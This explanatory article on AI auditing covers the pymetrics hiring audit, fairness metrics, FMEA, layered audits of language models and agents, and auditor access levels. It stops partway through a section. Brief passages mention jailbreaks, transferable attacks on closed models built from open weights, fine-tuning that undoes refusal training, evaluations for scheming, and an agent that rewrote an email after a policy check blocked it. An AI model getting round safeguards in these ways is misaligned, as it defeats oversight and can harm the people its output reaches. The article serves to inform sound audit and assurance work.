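# AI audits and the other methods of a responsible AI programme

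## What is an AI audit, and what is a responsible AI programme?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a finding. The system may sort job applications, flag welfare claims for investigation or answer questions from the public. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own promises. A responsible AI programme is the wider set of policies, people, checks and repairs that an organisation uses to try to keep its AI from doing harm. The difference is easiest to see in a case where outsiders audited a system and other researchers later obtained the records of its use.

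### A hiring tool that passed

pymetrics, a company founded in 2013, screened job applicants for large employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing. For each job the company trained a model to tell the play of people already doing that job from the play of other people, and the model then scored every applicant between 0 and 1. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the average position drew 2,404 applications, so an applicant who scored below 0.5 and received a "do not recommend" was unlikely to reach a human reader.

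pymetrics promised employers that its models satisfied the four-fifths rule, a guideline of US employment regulators. The rule rests on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group if the gap is also too large to put down to chance.

In summer 2020 a team at Northeastern University audited that promise. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe five checks in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They read the source code and confirmed that it computed the impact ratio correctly for seven groups, five defined by race or ethnicity and two by gender. They confirmed that the models did not take race or gender as an input. They tried to trick the software into approving a biased model by feeding it doctored data, and failed. They found that two data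 scientists had to complete a checklist before any release. They also tested the step that fills in missing data, and found that it affected demographic groups differently but had no substantive effect on the fairness tests. pymetrics passed the audit, subject to limitations that the team set out.

Those limitations were large. The team did not examine whether the games measure ability or predict performance at work, and it did not try other definitions of fairness or look at groups outside the seven. The first omission is common. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé-screening tools, criticises fairness evaluations for often assuming that the tool is competent. A tool that recommended applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every group, even though it did not measure ability.

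Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately. Among the positions with enough data to test, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

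Pooling can hide such a pattern. Suppose the model for one job recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67, while the model for another job recommends 180 of 300 from each group. The pooled rates are 55% and 60%, and the ratio rises to 0.92. The records also showed a harm that no impact ratio can measure, because the ratio compares groups, not individuals. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than expected by chance.

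These figures do not contradict the audit, because a model can meet the ratio on one set of people and miss it on another. Wilson and colleagues examined a procedure that pymetrics ran before releasing a model, using stored data from earlier players, while Bommasani and colleagues counted what happened to the people who applied. An auditor could recommend further work, but the vendor and the employers had to do it. They had to work out the ratio for each job as applications arrived, a step that pymetrics listed in its own procedure but that lay outside the five checks. They also had to retrain or withdraw the models that missed the ratio, find out whether the games predict anything useful, and deal with applicants who wanted to know why they had heard nothing.

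### Mitigation, residual risk and assurance

A mitigation is any change that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Examples include retraining a model, having a recruiter read the rejected applications, and not using the system at all. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics did not release a model for a job if it could not train one that met the rule.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations are in place. For example, a model with an impact ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule but still recommends one group at a rate 18% below that of another. An auditor can measure that gap, but the managers who use the model decide whether to accept it, within any legal limits.

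Assurance is the wider work of giving other people justified confidence in a system, and audits are one part of it, along with test results, documentation and certificates. *Towards algorithm auditing*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, instead treats assurance as the outcome of an audit, a declaration that a system conforms to set standards. The essay cautions that this declaration covers only the laws or standards the auditor worked against, and the same limit applies under either definition. For example, the pymetrics audit applied one rule to seven groups, so an employer who hears that pymetrics passed learns nothing about privacy or about whether the games pick good workers.

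### Who audits, and how much they look at

In a first-party audit an organisation examines itself. The more useful form is the internal audit, in which staff who do not build the system examine the work of those who do. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that internal audits let developers improve a product before release, but that outsiders put little trust in them, partly because companies rarely share the results. Outsiders conduct external audits, either under contract to the organisation (a second-party audit) or independently of it (a third-party audit).

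Audit contracts differ so much that readers can learn little from the word "audit" alone. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit, compares the pymetrics audit with one that the consultancy ORCAA performed for HireVue, a vendor of video-interview software. HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report, which did not disclose how much the company had influenced its wording. The Northeastern team that audited pymetrics was paid in advance through a research grant, published the contract and kept the right to publish any findings. Other scholars still criticised this arrangement as a conflict of interest. There is still no agreement on who should conduct audits and what access they should have.

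Audits also differ in breadth, and the narrowest examine only a system's outputs. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion tools, requires this kind of audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires an independent auditor to calculate at least the selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor may pool records from several employers, even if they hired for different types of job. Pooling across jobs hid the disparities in the pymetrics records, so a New York audit could fail to detect the same fault in another tool.

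A broad audit covers both the system and the organisation behind it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, requires a similar audit of a platform's processes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They want auditors to examine software, computing hardware and governance together, including how a company protects its models from theft, uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions. They argue that risk arises from how these interact, so testing a model in isolation can lead to a wrong conclusion about the company.

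A broader inquiry, however, gives an organisation more room to choose what it examines and to play down what it would rather not discuss. A single ratio with a threshold is easy to compare and hard to explain away, and Bogen credits narrow tests with prompting specific repairs for that reason.

### What an audit is for

Bogen's survey, published in January 2025, sorts the purposes of AI assessment into four aims:

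- inform: find out what a system does and what risks it carries
- evaluate: judge whether the system, its safeguards or the organisation's practices are adequate
- communicate: make the system and its effects understandable to the people concerned
- change: give organisations a reason to behave differently

The pymetrics audit served to inform and evaluate and, once the team published it, to communicate. For change to happen, somebody else has to act. Bogen observes that nearly all proposals for assessment presume that it will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks it uncovers, but they differ widely in their assumptions about how.

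New York's law requires an employer to commission an audit every year and publish a summary. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so it does not require an employer to stop using a tool when the audit points to a disparate impact. An employer who ignores such a result still takes a legal risk because other laws prohibit discrimination, but the pressure to act then comes from those laws and their enforcers. Bogen also cites research showing that companies often do not act on bad results from their own evaluations.

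An audit sometimes leads to repairs even when no law requires them. The Gender Shades study compared how accurately commercial systems identified gender from faces of different skin tones. Its researchers credit the study with prompting three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially, though the providers still had to decide to make the repairs.

Accountability for an AI system requires more than publication. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines it as a relation in which a forum, a group of people with standing to judge, can demand information, discuss it with the responsible party and impose a sanction intended to bring about updates to the system. Kun cites the pymetrics audit as a good example of accountability, but notes that it skipped the discussion and that the only sanction was the announcement of the results. This assessment seems generous, because the forum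 was a team of academics working under a grant from pymetrics, and rejected applicants had no place in it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which reviewed early audits of hiring systems, concluded more cautiously that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

### One tool among several

An early statement of that view came in April 2020, when Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). Many AI developers had by then announced ethics principles, which bound nobody and which outsiders could not check. The report proposed ten mechanisms for turning such principles into claims that others could verify. Six concerned software and hardware; OpenAI's summary of the report lists, among others, audit trails (logs of how developers built and ran a system) and computing power for academic researchers.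 The other four were institutional, and each answered a particular problem:

- Third-party auditing: outsiders cannot see into the development process, so they cannot easily check what a developer claims.
- Red teaming, a deliberate attempt by testers to make a system fail or misbehave so that developers can repair the fault: developers struggle to foresee "unknown unknowns", including weaknesses that malicious users might exploit.
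- Bias and safety bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws: people outside a company have little incentive to look for flaws and no formal channel for reporting them.
- Incident sharing: a developer that publishes its failures bears the embarrassment alone while everyone else gets the lesson, so few developers do it.

Auditing differed from the other mechanisms in the scheme because an auditor can also judge the quality of the other work, such as a company's red teaming. Still, all four mechanisms mainly produce evidence or encourage people to look for it, and whether problems get fixed depends on what the developer does next. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* concedes that the ability to verify claims would not be enough by itself, and that sharing incidents does not ensure that anyone deals with them. Six years later, Brundage and colleagues similarly described their more ambitious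 audits as a complement to internal safety work and regulation.

A responsible AI programme has to supply the rest. The table groups the main methods by what they do, using the hiring tool as an example. Some methods serve more than one function.

| Function | Main methods | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Impact assessment (a written forecast, before use, of whom a system may harm and how), audit, red teaming, bounties | Calculate the impact ratio for each job; test whether the games predict performance |
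| Repair | Mitigation, such as retraining, human review, limits on use or withdrawal | Retrain or withdraw the models that fail |
| Watch | Monitoring (continuing measurement in real use), incident reports, repeat audits | Recalculate the ratios as applications arrive |
| Answer for | Published findings, explanations, appeals, sanctions | Tell rejected applicants why, and let them contest the result |

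## How is an audit carried out, step by step?

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors begin with documents and interviews and leave most of their testing to the fourth stage. The paper, written mostly by people who worked at Google, is for auditors inside the company that develops a system. These auditors can see the system's code and data and can advise against a release before the system affects anyone.

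The paper follows two projects at an invented consultancy, Company X. One client runs photo booths and wants a smile detector that triggers the camera. The other wants a child abuse screening tool, similar to those some child welfare agencies use to help decide which reports to investigate. Both audits use Company X's five principles as their criteria: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy.

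### The five stages

During scoping, the auditors work mainly from documents and have little contact with the system itself. The product team gives them a requirements document, which describes what the product should do, and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors look at similar products elsewhere and write an ethical review of the planned use, which considers who the system is likely to affect and how. They also write a social impact assessment, which also rates how severe the possible harms are. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer, while an error by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to contribute to the review, since developers may not notice their own assumptions.

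In the mapping stage, the auditors list the people involved in building the system, map the development process, write an overview of the engineering and read the records of earlier versions. They also interview the staff, because decisions that each made sense to one team can still add up to a harmful product. They then begin a list of ways the system could fail. For example, a smile detector may exclude people with autism, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs. False alarms from the screening tool could overwhelm the staff and separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

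In artifact collection, the auditors gather the records that the developers should already have. They work through a checklist, which can include a datasheet (how a dataset was created and what it contains) and a model card (what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups). If the product team never wrote these documents, the auditors can require the team to write them or do it themselves. The auditors learn from the photo booth's model card that a client could misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, the public set of celebrity photographs used to train the detector, and shows that about 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger.

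The testers start with the highest-ranked failures from the mapping stage. Much of their work is adversarial testing, using inputs they expect to break the system. For the photo booth, they try images designed to confuse the detector and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups. For the screening tool, they enter profiles of varied families and change details that correlate with race or income to see whether the prediction changes. They record the results in a risk chart, where they rate each risk high, medium or low according to how likely and how severe the failure is. Both projects also put the privacy principle at risk, because the screening tool uses children's records and the photo booth uses faces, which are biometric data.

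In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles, and the outcomes for the two projects differ. For the photo booth, the auditors and engineers write a mitigation plan together. The engineers could retrain the detector on more varied faces, ask customers to opt in on the screen, leave the automatic trigger off by default, and tell customers how the company stores images of their faces. Once they have made these changes, Company X could approve the product. It may delay or cancel the screening tool, because it would first have to examine whether the use is ethical at all and whether its team could make the repairs such a risky system needs.

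The auditors finish with a summary report and a design history file, which collects the documents from the whole process so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. The engineers and their managers are then responsible for carrying out the mitigation plan.

Raji and colleagues invented both projects, so the outcomes illustrate the method but are not evidence that it works. A real audit of a system that detects hip fractures provides some evidence. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages for medicine and uses that audit as its example. According to a Lancet Digital Health editorial, *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the auditors identified conditions in which the system failed repeatedly and found that its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detects, dropped at the cut-off score chosen in advance.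 The audit took place before clinical use, so a hospital could learn of these faults before they affected patients. A hospital usually cannot retrain a vendor's model, but Liu and colleagues point out that the hospital may control the circumstances in which staff use the model.

Outside auditors often need a different sequence. Kun describes a seven-stage scheme that Ojewale and colleagues based on interviews and a review of 435 audit tools. It begins with discovering that an AI system is in use, which is not always obvious. Later stages include collecting data from outside when auditors cannot query the system directly, presenting the results so that the public can understand them, and pressing for change. Kun observes that no stage corresponds neatly to updating the system. The internal sequence at least ends with a repair plan that the engineers helped to write.

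### Choosing what to test first

Auditors can rarely test every failure they can think of. Raji and colleagues set the order with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that dates from a US military procedure of 1949, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, break it into seven steps:

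1. List everything the system has to do.
2. List the ways in which each function could go wrong, known as failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur.
5. Identify how anyone would notice the failure and score how hard it is to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores.
7. Recommend an action for each failure, starting with the highest product.

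The product is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The detection score must be high when a failure is hard to notice. Rismani and colleagues print this scale in reverse, which would give priority to the failures that are easiest to catch. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses the correct direction, and its highest score is for failures with more than a one-in-five chance of going unnoticed. In an example from cancer imaging, one error has a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 10, which multiply to 240 out of a possible 1,000.

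Suppose the auditors of the child abuse tool score a missed case 10 for severity and 3 for occurrence. They score it 8 for detection, because nobody visits a family that the tool did not flag. The result is 10 × 3 × 8 = 240. A duplicate record that sends two caseworkers to the same home might score 2 × 6 × 2 = 24, so the auditors test for missed cases first.

Multiplying the scores can also mislead auditors. A fatal but very rare failure (10 × 1 × 4) gets the same 40 points as a frequent nuisance (2 × 5 × 4), so auditors should look at the most severe failures separately, whatever their total. The scores are expert judgements, and Liu and colleagues warn that FMEA has problems with reproducibility and completeness. They value it as a guide to critical thinking but do not use it to establish whether a system is acceptable.

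The risk chart in Raji and colleagues' testing stage combines likelihood and severity but drops the detection score. The auditors estimate likelihood from how often the system failed during adversarial testing, and severity from the impact assessment and the interviews. The likelihood estimate is weak because testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so the system may fail far more often in their tests than in ordinary use. Testers also cannot count failures that nobody thought to test for.

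FMEA also examines a system piece by piece, and according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, it cannot detect complex failures of the whole. Rismani and colleagues describe an alternative, system theoretic process analysis. Its users draw the chain of control around a system, including the people in it, and look for instructions or feedback that are missing, wrong or late. In the screening case, they might notice that a caseworker receives the score only after closing the file, even though the model itself works. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners, who thought both methods could bring structure to their work but would be difficult to fit into fast product schedules. These first impressions do not show that either method finds more harms.

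### Measuring errors in two groups

Auditors testing a system for unequal treatment usually start by counting its right and wrong decisions in each group. The invented figures below describe a screening tool that flags families for investigation.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, child at risk (true positives) | 150 | 90 |
| Flagged, child not at risk (false positives) | 100 | 60 |
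| Not flagged, child at risk (false negatives) | 50 | 30 |
| Not flagged, child not at risk (true negatives) | 700 | 820 |
| All families | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Several measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ whole group | 25% | 15% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all families with no child at risk | 12.5% | 6.8% |
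| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all flagged | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ whole group | 10% | 6% |

The impact ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold in the US four-fifths rule. In hiring, where selection is a benefit, a ratio of 0.6 would suggest that group B is disadvantaged. Here selection leads to an investigation, so group A bears the heavier burden. An auditor therefore has to decide whether selection helps or harms people before interpreting the ratio.

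The other measures disagree about whether the tool treats the groups equally. A flag is equally reliable in both, since 40% of flags are wrong in each. But a family with no child at risk is almost twice as likely to face an investigation if it belongs to group A. The difference arises because 20% of families in group A have a child at risk, against 12% in group B. If *p* is that share, *d* the false discovery rate and *m* the share of at-risk children whom the tool misses, then:

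false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [d ÷ (1 − d)] × (1 − m)

In the example, *d* is 40% and *m* is 25% for both groups, so only *p* can make the false positive rates differ. When *p* differs between the groups, no tool can be equal on all three error measures for both groups unless it raises no false alarms or misses every child at risk.

A well-known example of this kind of conflict is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same risk in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that an auditing tool validated both sides'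 claims. Better statistics could not settle the dispute, because the two sides were using different criteria.

Auditors often lack the data for some of these measures. If an agency investigates only the families that the tool flags, it can calculate the false discovery rate but may never learn how many children the tool missed. It needs that number to calculate the false positive rate. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the correct answers may arrive late or never once a system is in use. Selection rates are easier to audit because they can be calculated without those answers.

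Even complete data would not settle how close to parity the groups have to be, and Raji and colleagues leave that question open. Safety engineers usually set a level below which they treat a risk as tolerable. The paper suggests that organisations could develop similar standards for ethical harms, but it does not propose any. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for selection in employment, but it does not define how many mistaken investigations or missed children are too many.

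Closing the gap in selection rates may open a gap in missed cases. Suppose the agency cuts group A's flags from 250 to 150, so that both groups have a selection rate of 15% and the impact ratio becomes 1. If the dropped flags were as accurate as the rest, 40 families avoid a mistaken investigation, but the tool misses 60 more children at risk. It now misses 55% of the at-risk children in group A and 25% of those in group B. Raji and colleagues describe the choice between false positives and false negatives as a question about values, which nobody can answer without stating the organisation's values. The best time to state them is during scoping, because a team that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that its product meets.

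### What changes for large language models

A smile detector has one task, so auditors can list the ways it might fail. This is harder for a large language model, which generates text in response to a prompt, because it can support thousands of products that its developer did not plan. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the work into three layers and recommends that independent outsiders carry it out.

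A governance audit examines the company that provides the model. The auditors review its management of risk and quality, create a record of how it designed and trained the model, and establish who is responsible if something fails. A model audit examines the model itself after its initial training and before anyone builds it into a product. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least four characteristics:

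- performance across many tasks
- robustness to unexpected or hostile prompts
- information security, meaning how hard it is to extract personal data from the training set
- truthfulness

An application audit examines one product built on the model. The auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal and fits the uses the provider intended. They then study its effects on people, before release and while it is in use.

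Suppose a child welfare agency buys an assistant that uses a language model to summarise case files. The governance auditors would check whether the provider has told its customers what the model is unsuitable for. The model auditors might find that it invents details when a document is long, and the application auditors would then test the agency's summaries for invented details about families. The application auditors' records of such errors should go back to the provider, so it can improve the model and correct its documentation. The governance auditors also check that the provider has a procedure for using those records. Mökander and colleagues regard this exchange as essential, because none of the three audits gives enough assurance alone.

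Some harms become visible only when a model is used in a particular application. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the law, so a model auditor can find skewed training data but cannot say much about whether a future product will discriminate unlawfully. General benchmarks such as TruthfulQA have a similar limit. TruthfulQA uses 817 questions in 38 subject areas to give a percentage score for truthfulness, but Mökander and colleagues caution that a high score does not mean a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

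Auditors must again set a threshold here, often without even a rule of thumb. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that regulation has supplied some definitions of fairness, while much work on AI safety still relies on recognising unsafe behaviour on sight. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how one audit firm sets its thresholds in advance. Its example uses published test results for an early version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The testers placed email addresses in the model's input and measured how often it revealed them. The model did so in 0% of trials when given no example of a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. On the firm's scale, these rates have severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The grade is based on the worst result, so it is E, the lowest.

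Taking the worst result is sensible for this risk, since an average of 45% would hide that the model's protection held only against the simplest attempt. The thresholds are harder to defend. A disclosure rate of 60% gets the top severity if a user supplied the personal data, but 30% is enough if the model memorised the data during training. The reasoning is that nobody knew of the exposure in the second case. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these figures a first-pass calibration. Their firm sells audits and keeps most of its other thresholds private, so an outsider who receives a grade may be unable to check how much harm that grade allows.

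### Systems built from several models and tools

By 2026 many AI products combined several models with databases, other software and human reviewers. Each part can pass its own test while the combination fails. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on audits that look at how such parts work together. They distinguish three places where an auditor should look, and illustrate each with a hospital:

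- between the components of one system: whether the transfer of patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output
- between a system and its surroundings: how doctors use the system's recommendations when they decide which patients to treat first
- between AI systems: how one model's summaries of patient records affect another model that predicts risk and guides treatment

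About two-thirds of the publications in the review proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor. Fewer than 30% covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Model providers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Some authors claimed to audit a system but measured only the accuracy of the model inside it. Davis and colleagues searched the databases in November 2024, so their figures largely exclude work from the following two years.

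Much of that later work concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as databases, email and payment services. An agent can reach the right answer in an unacceptable way, for example by reading files it had no permission to open. *AgentAudit* (2026) proposes recording every step of a task and then evaluating the planner, tools, memory and language model separately. An auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell which part caused an error, or whether a part failed without affecting the answer.

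Such an audit depends on what the system recorded at the time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and sends an email on behalf of an employee. The recipient later complains that the email disclosed confidential information. The log shows the database query and the email, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

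Nian and colleagues say that the records must allow an auditor to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A single missing field can make it impossible to determine compliance. For example, if a rule requires a user's approval before each payment and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed, however many other events the log contains. The auditor should then report the finding as "undecidable", not as a pass.

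For agents, artifact collection has to start before the audit, because nobody can reliably recreate evidence that the system never saved. Nian and colleagues tested software that checks each action before the agent takes it and keeps a record that reveals later tampering. The software added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to go without such a record. Privacy is a more serious constraint, since a log detailed enough to explain the email may also contain the customer records that the agent read.

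## Who should carry out an audit, and what must they be allowed to see?

An auditor can use records like these only if the organisation hands them over. Internal auditors can usually get them, and can also read the code, examine the training data and ask the engineers why they chose a particular threshold. But their employer pays them and would prefer a finding that the product is ready. Outside auditors risk less by reporting problems, but many of them can only put questions to the system and study its answers.

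Outside auditors sometimes have good access. The pymetrics auditors read the company's source code, but the disparities between jobs appeared only in the records of real applicants. Who carries out an audit and what evidence they examine both limit what it can find.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In the table, a model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the values it computes while turning an input into an output.

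| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Run test sets and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Search for failures systematically, study what the model represents, look for hidden abilities |
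| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, details of use | Trace a fault to its cause and judge the developer's decisions |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three. An auditor may have a model's weights without knowing what data the developer trained it on, or may read every document without being able to run the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a failure with an unusual trigger. A query can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of queries can prove its absence without further assumptions about the system. Auditors also cannot tell which part of a product produced a response, such as whether a chatbot's model declined a dangerous request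 or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access allows stronger tests. An auditor who can only query a chatbot can check whether it tailors its answers to a user's politics only by collecting conversations and looking for signs of pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a second program to predict, from the chatbot's activations, whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the program cannot predict this, the chatbot probably does not hold the information it would need to pander, though the program might just be inaccurate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

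An auditor with the weights can also calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, which is much faster than trial and error. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023, by using this method on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then found that the attacks worked on the closed ones too. Outsiders can therefore sometimes get the benefits of white-box access without having the weights of the model they are auditing, but not reliably.

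Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but retraining them on a few new examples can undo much of that training. An auditor who can retrain the model learns what it might do if a thief retrained it, or if a customer did so with the developer's permission.

Some faults are easiest to find in the training data. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that earlier users had overlooked. Documents about the training process can show, for instance, that the people who rated a model's answers were unrepresentative. Internal test results spare outside auditors from repeating tests and show how the developer responded to problems it found.

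*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries produce evidence about the actual system, work whatever is inside it, and carry less risk than stronger access. Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful, so the two papers are compatible. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. Records of decisions are enough to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, but a developer's claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon covers every possible input.

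Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues develop this idea into four assurance levels for frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks querying several versions of one system and see limited non-public information. At the next, they spend months or longer, interview staff, read internal safety documents and samples of training logs, and can test the model with its safeguards removed. Readers who know the level can judge how much to trust a favourable finding.

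### Secrecy and security

Developers worry that an auditor could leak a model or the methods behind it. A leak could expose a company's trade secrets and, if the model is dangerous, put the public at risk. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

The technical solution is to let auditors run their tests on the developer's computers through an interface that never releases the weights. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. The interface needs careful design, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some outputs that look harmless. The paper therefore suggests letting developers object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

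Developers can reduce the risk that auditors leak their secrets by having them work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. They can also use legal safeguards like those in financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to confidentiality and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

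Developers and evaluators have tried some of these arrangements. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined created secure enclaves for testing models. OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research time-limited access to the private written reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, so Apollo could look for signs of scheming.

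Companies are reluctant to grant deeper access partly for security reasons and partly because it could expose weak performance or careless risk management, which could damage their reputation or create legal liability. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone much beyond querying it. They feared that such limited audits would become the standard.

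### An internal audit function for frontier companies

Internal auditors avoid many of these problems because they already work within the company's security controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that frontier developers set up internal audit departments like those at banks and listed companies. A chief audit executive would lead the department, separately from the teams that build models or make them safe, and report to the board. The board would approve an audit plan based on the company's largest risks.

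The plan would cover three levels. Suppose users discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards and answer dangerous questions:

- A model-level audit measures how often the safeguards fail. The result goes out of date quickly as users invent new jailbreaks, and it does not tell the board whether a thief could copy the weights.
- A system-level audit checks whether the company's logs, alerts and response team would catch the misuse. It cannot establish how often jailbreaks succeed, or whether the company should have released the model.
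- A governance-level audit checks whether the right people approved the release with the right information. It cannot confirm that the safeguards or the alerts work.

Gomez and colleagues use the credit agency Equifax to illustrate the weakness of governance audits. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited. A board that received only a governance audit might have found little to worry about.

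Internal auditors also need more than policies and organisation charts. If they cannot interview staff or read incident records, they can confirm that a procedure exists but not that anyone follows it. Without logs, test results or access to the model, they can offer little or no assurance about the model itself. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state these limits in their conclusions.

The proposal allows the company to hire outsiders for some or all of this work, though the audit would then be partly second-party. Outside firms seem more independent, but they know less about the company and would have to receive its secrets. An in-house team knows the company better, but the public may feel that the company is checking its own work. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief who brings in specialists when needed. The British bank Monzo used all three arrangements between 2018 and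 2024, starting with a fully outsourced audit function and ending with a largely in-house one.

Gomez and colleagues support this design with precedents from other industries but do not test it at an AI company. A chief audit executive would also depend on a board that wants to hear about problems, which may be a lot to expect in a company controlled by its founders.

### What outsiders add

The companies see a limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, writes that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes, because a developer's own staff know its systems best. It describes three uses for these assessments. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. For example, they might find that a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon actually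 measures knowledge of textbook microbiology. They can also use their own methods to test how robust a safety claim is, or provide expertise that the developer's staff lack.

These uses give outsiders very different amounts of freedom. An assessor who confirms a developer's work stays within the developer's framework and may miss a risk it leaves out. An assessor who supplements the staff is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company. The Forum also lets the developer decide when an assessment happens and how deep it goes. Its main point is still sound, since an outsider who visits for a few weeks cannot run a company's safety work.

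For ordinary AI systems, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer outsiders a more complete procedure. They use "assurance" for work that examines how people built a system as well as how it performs, and that ends in advice on how to improve. Their framework has four parts:

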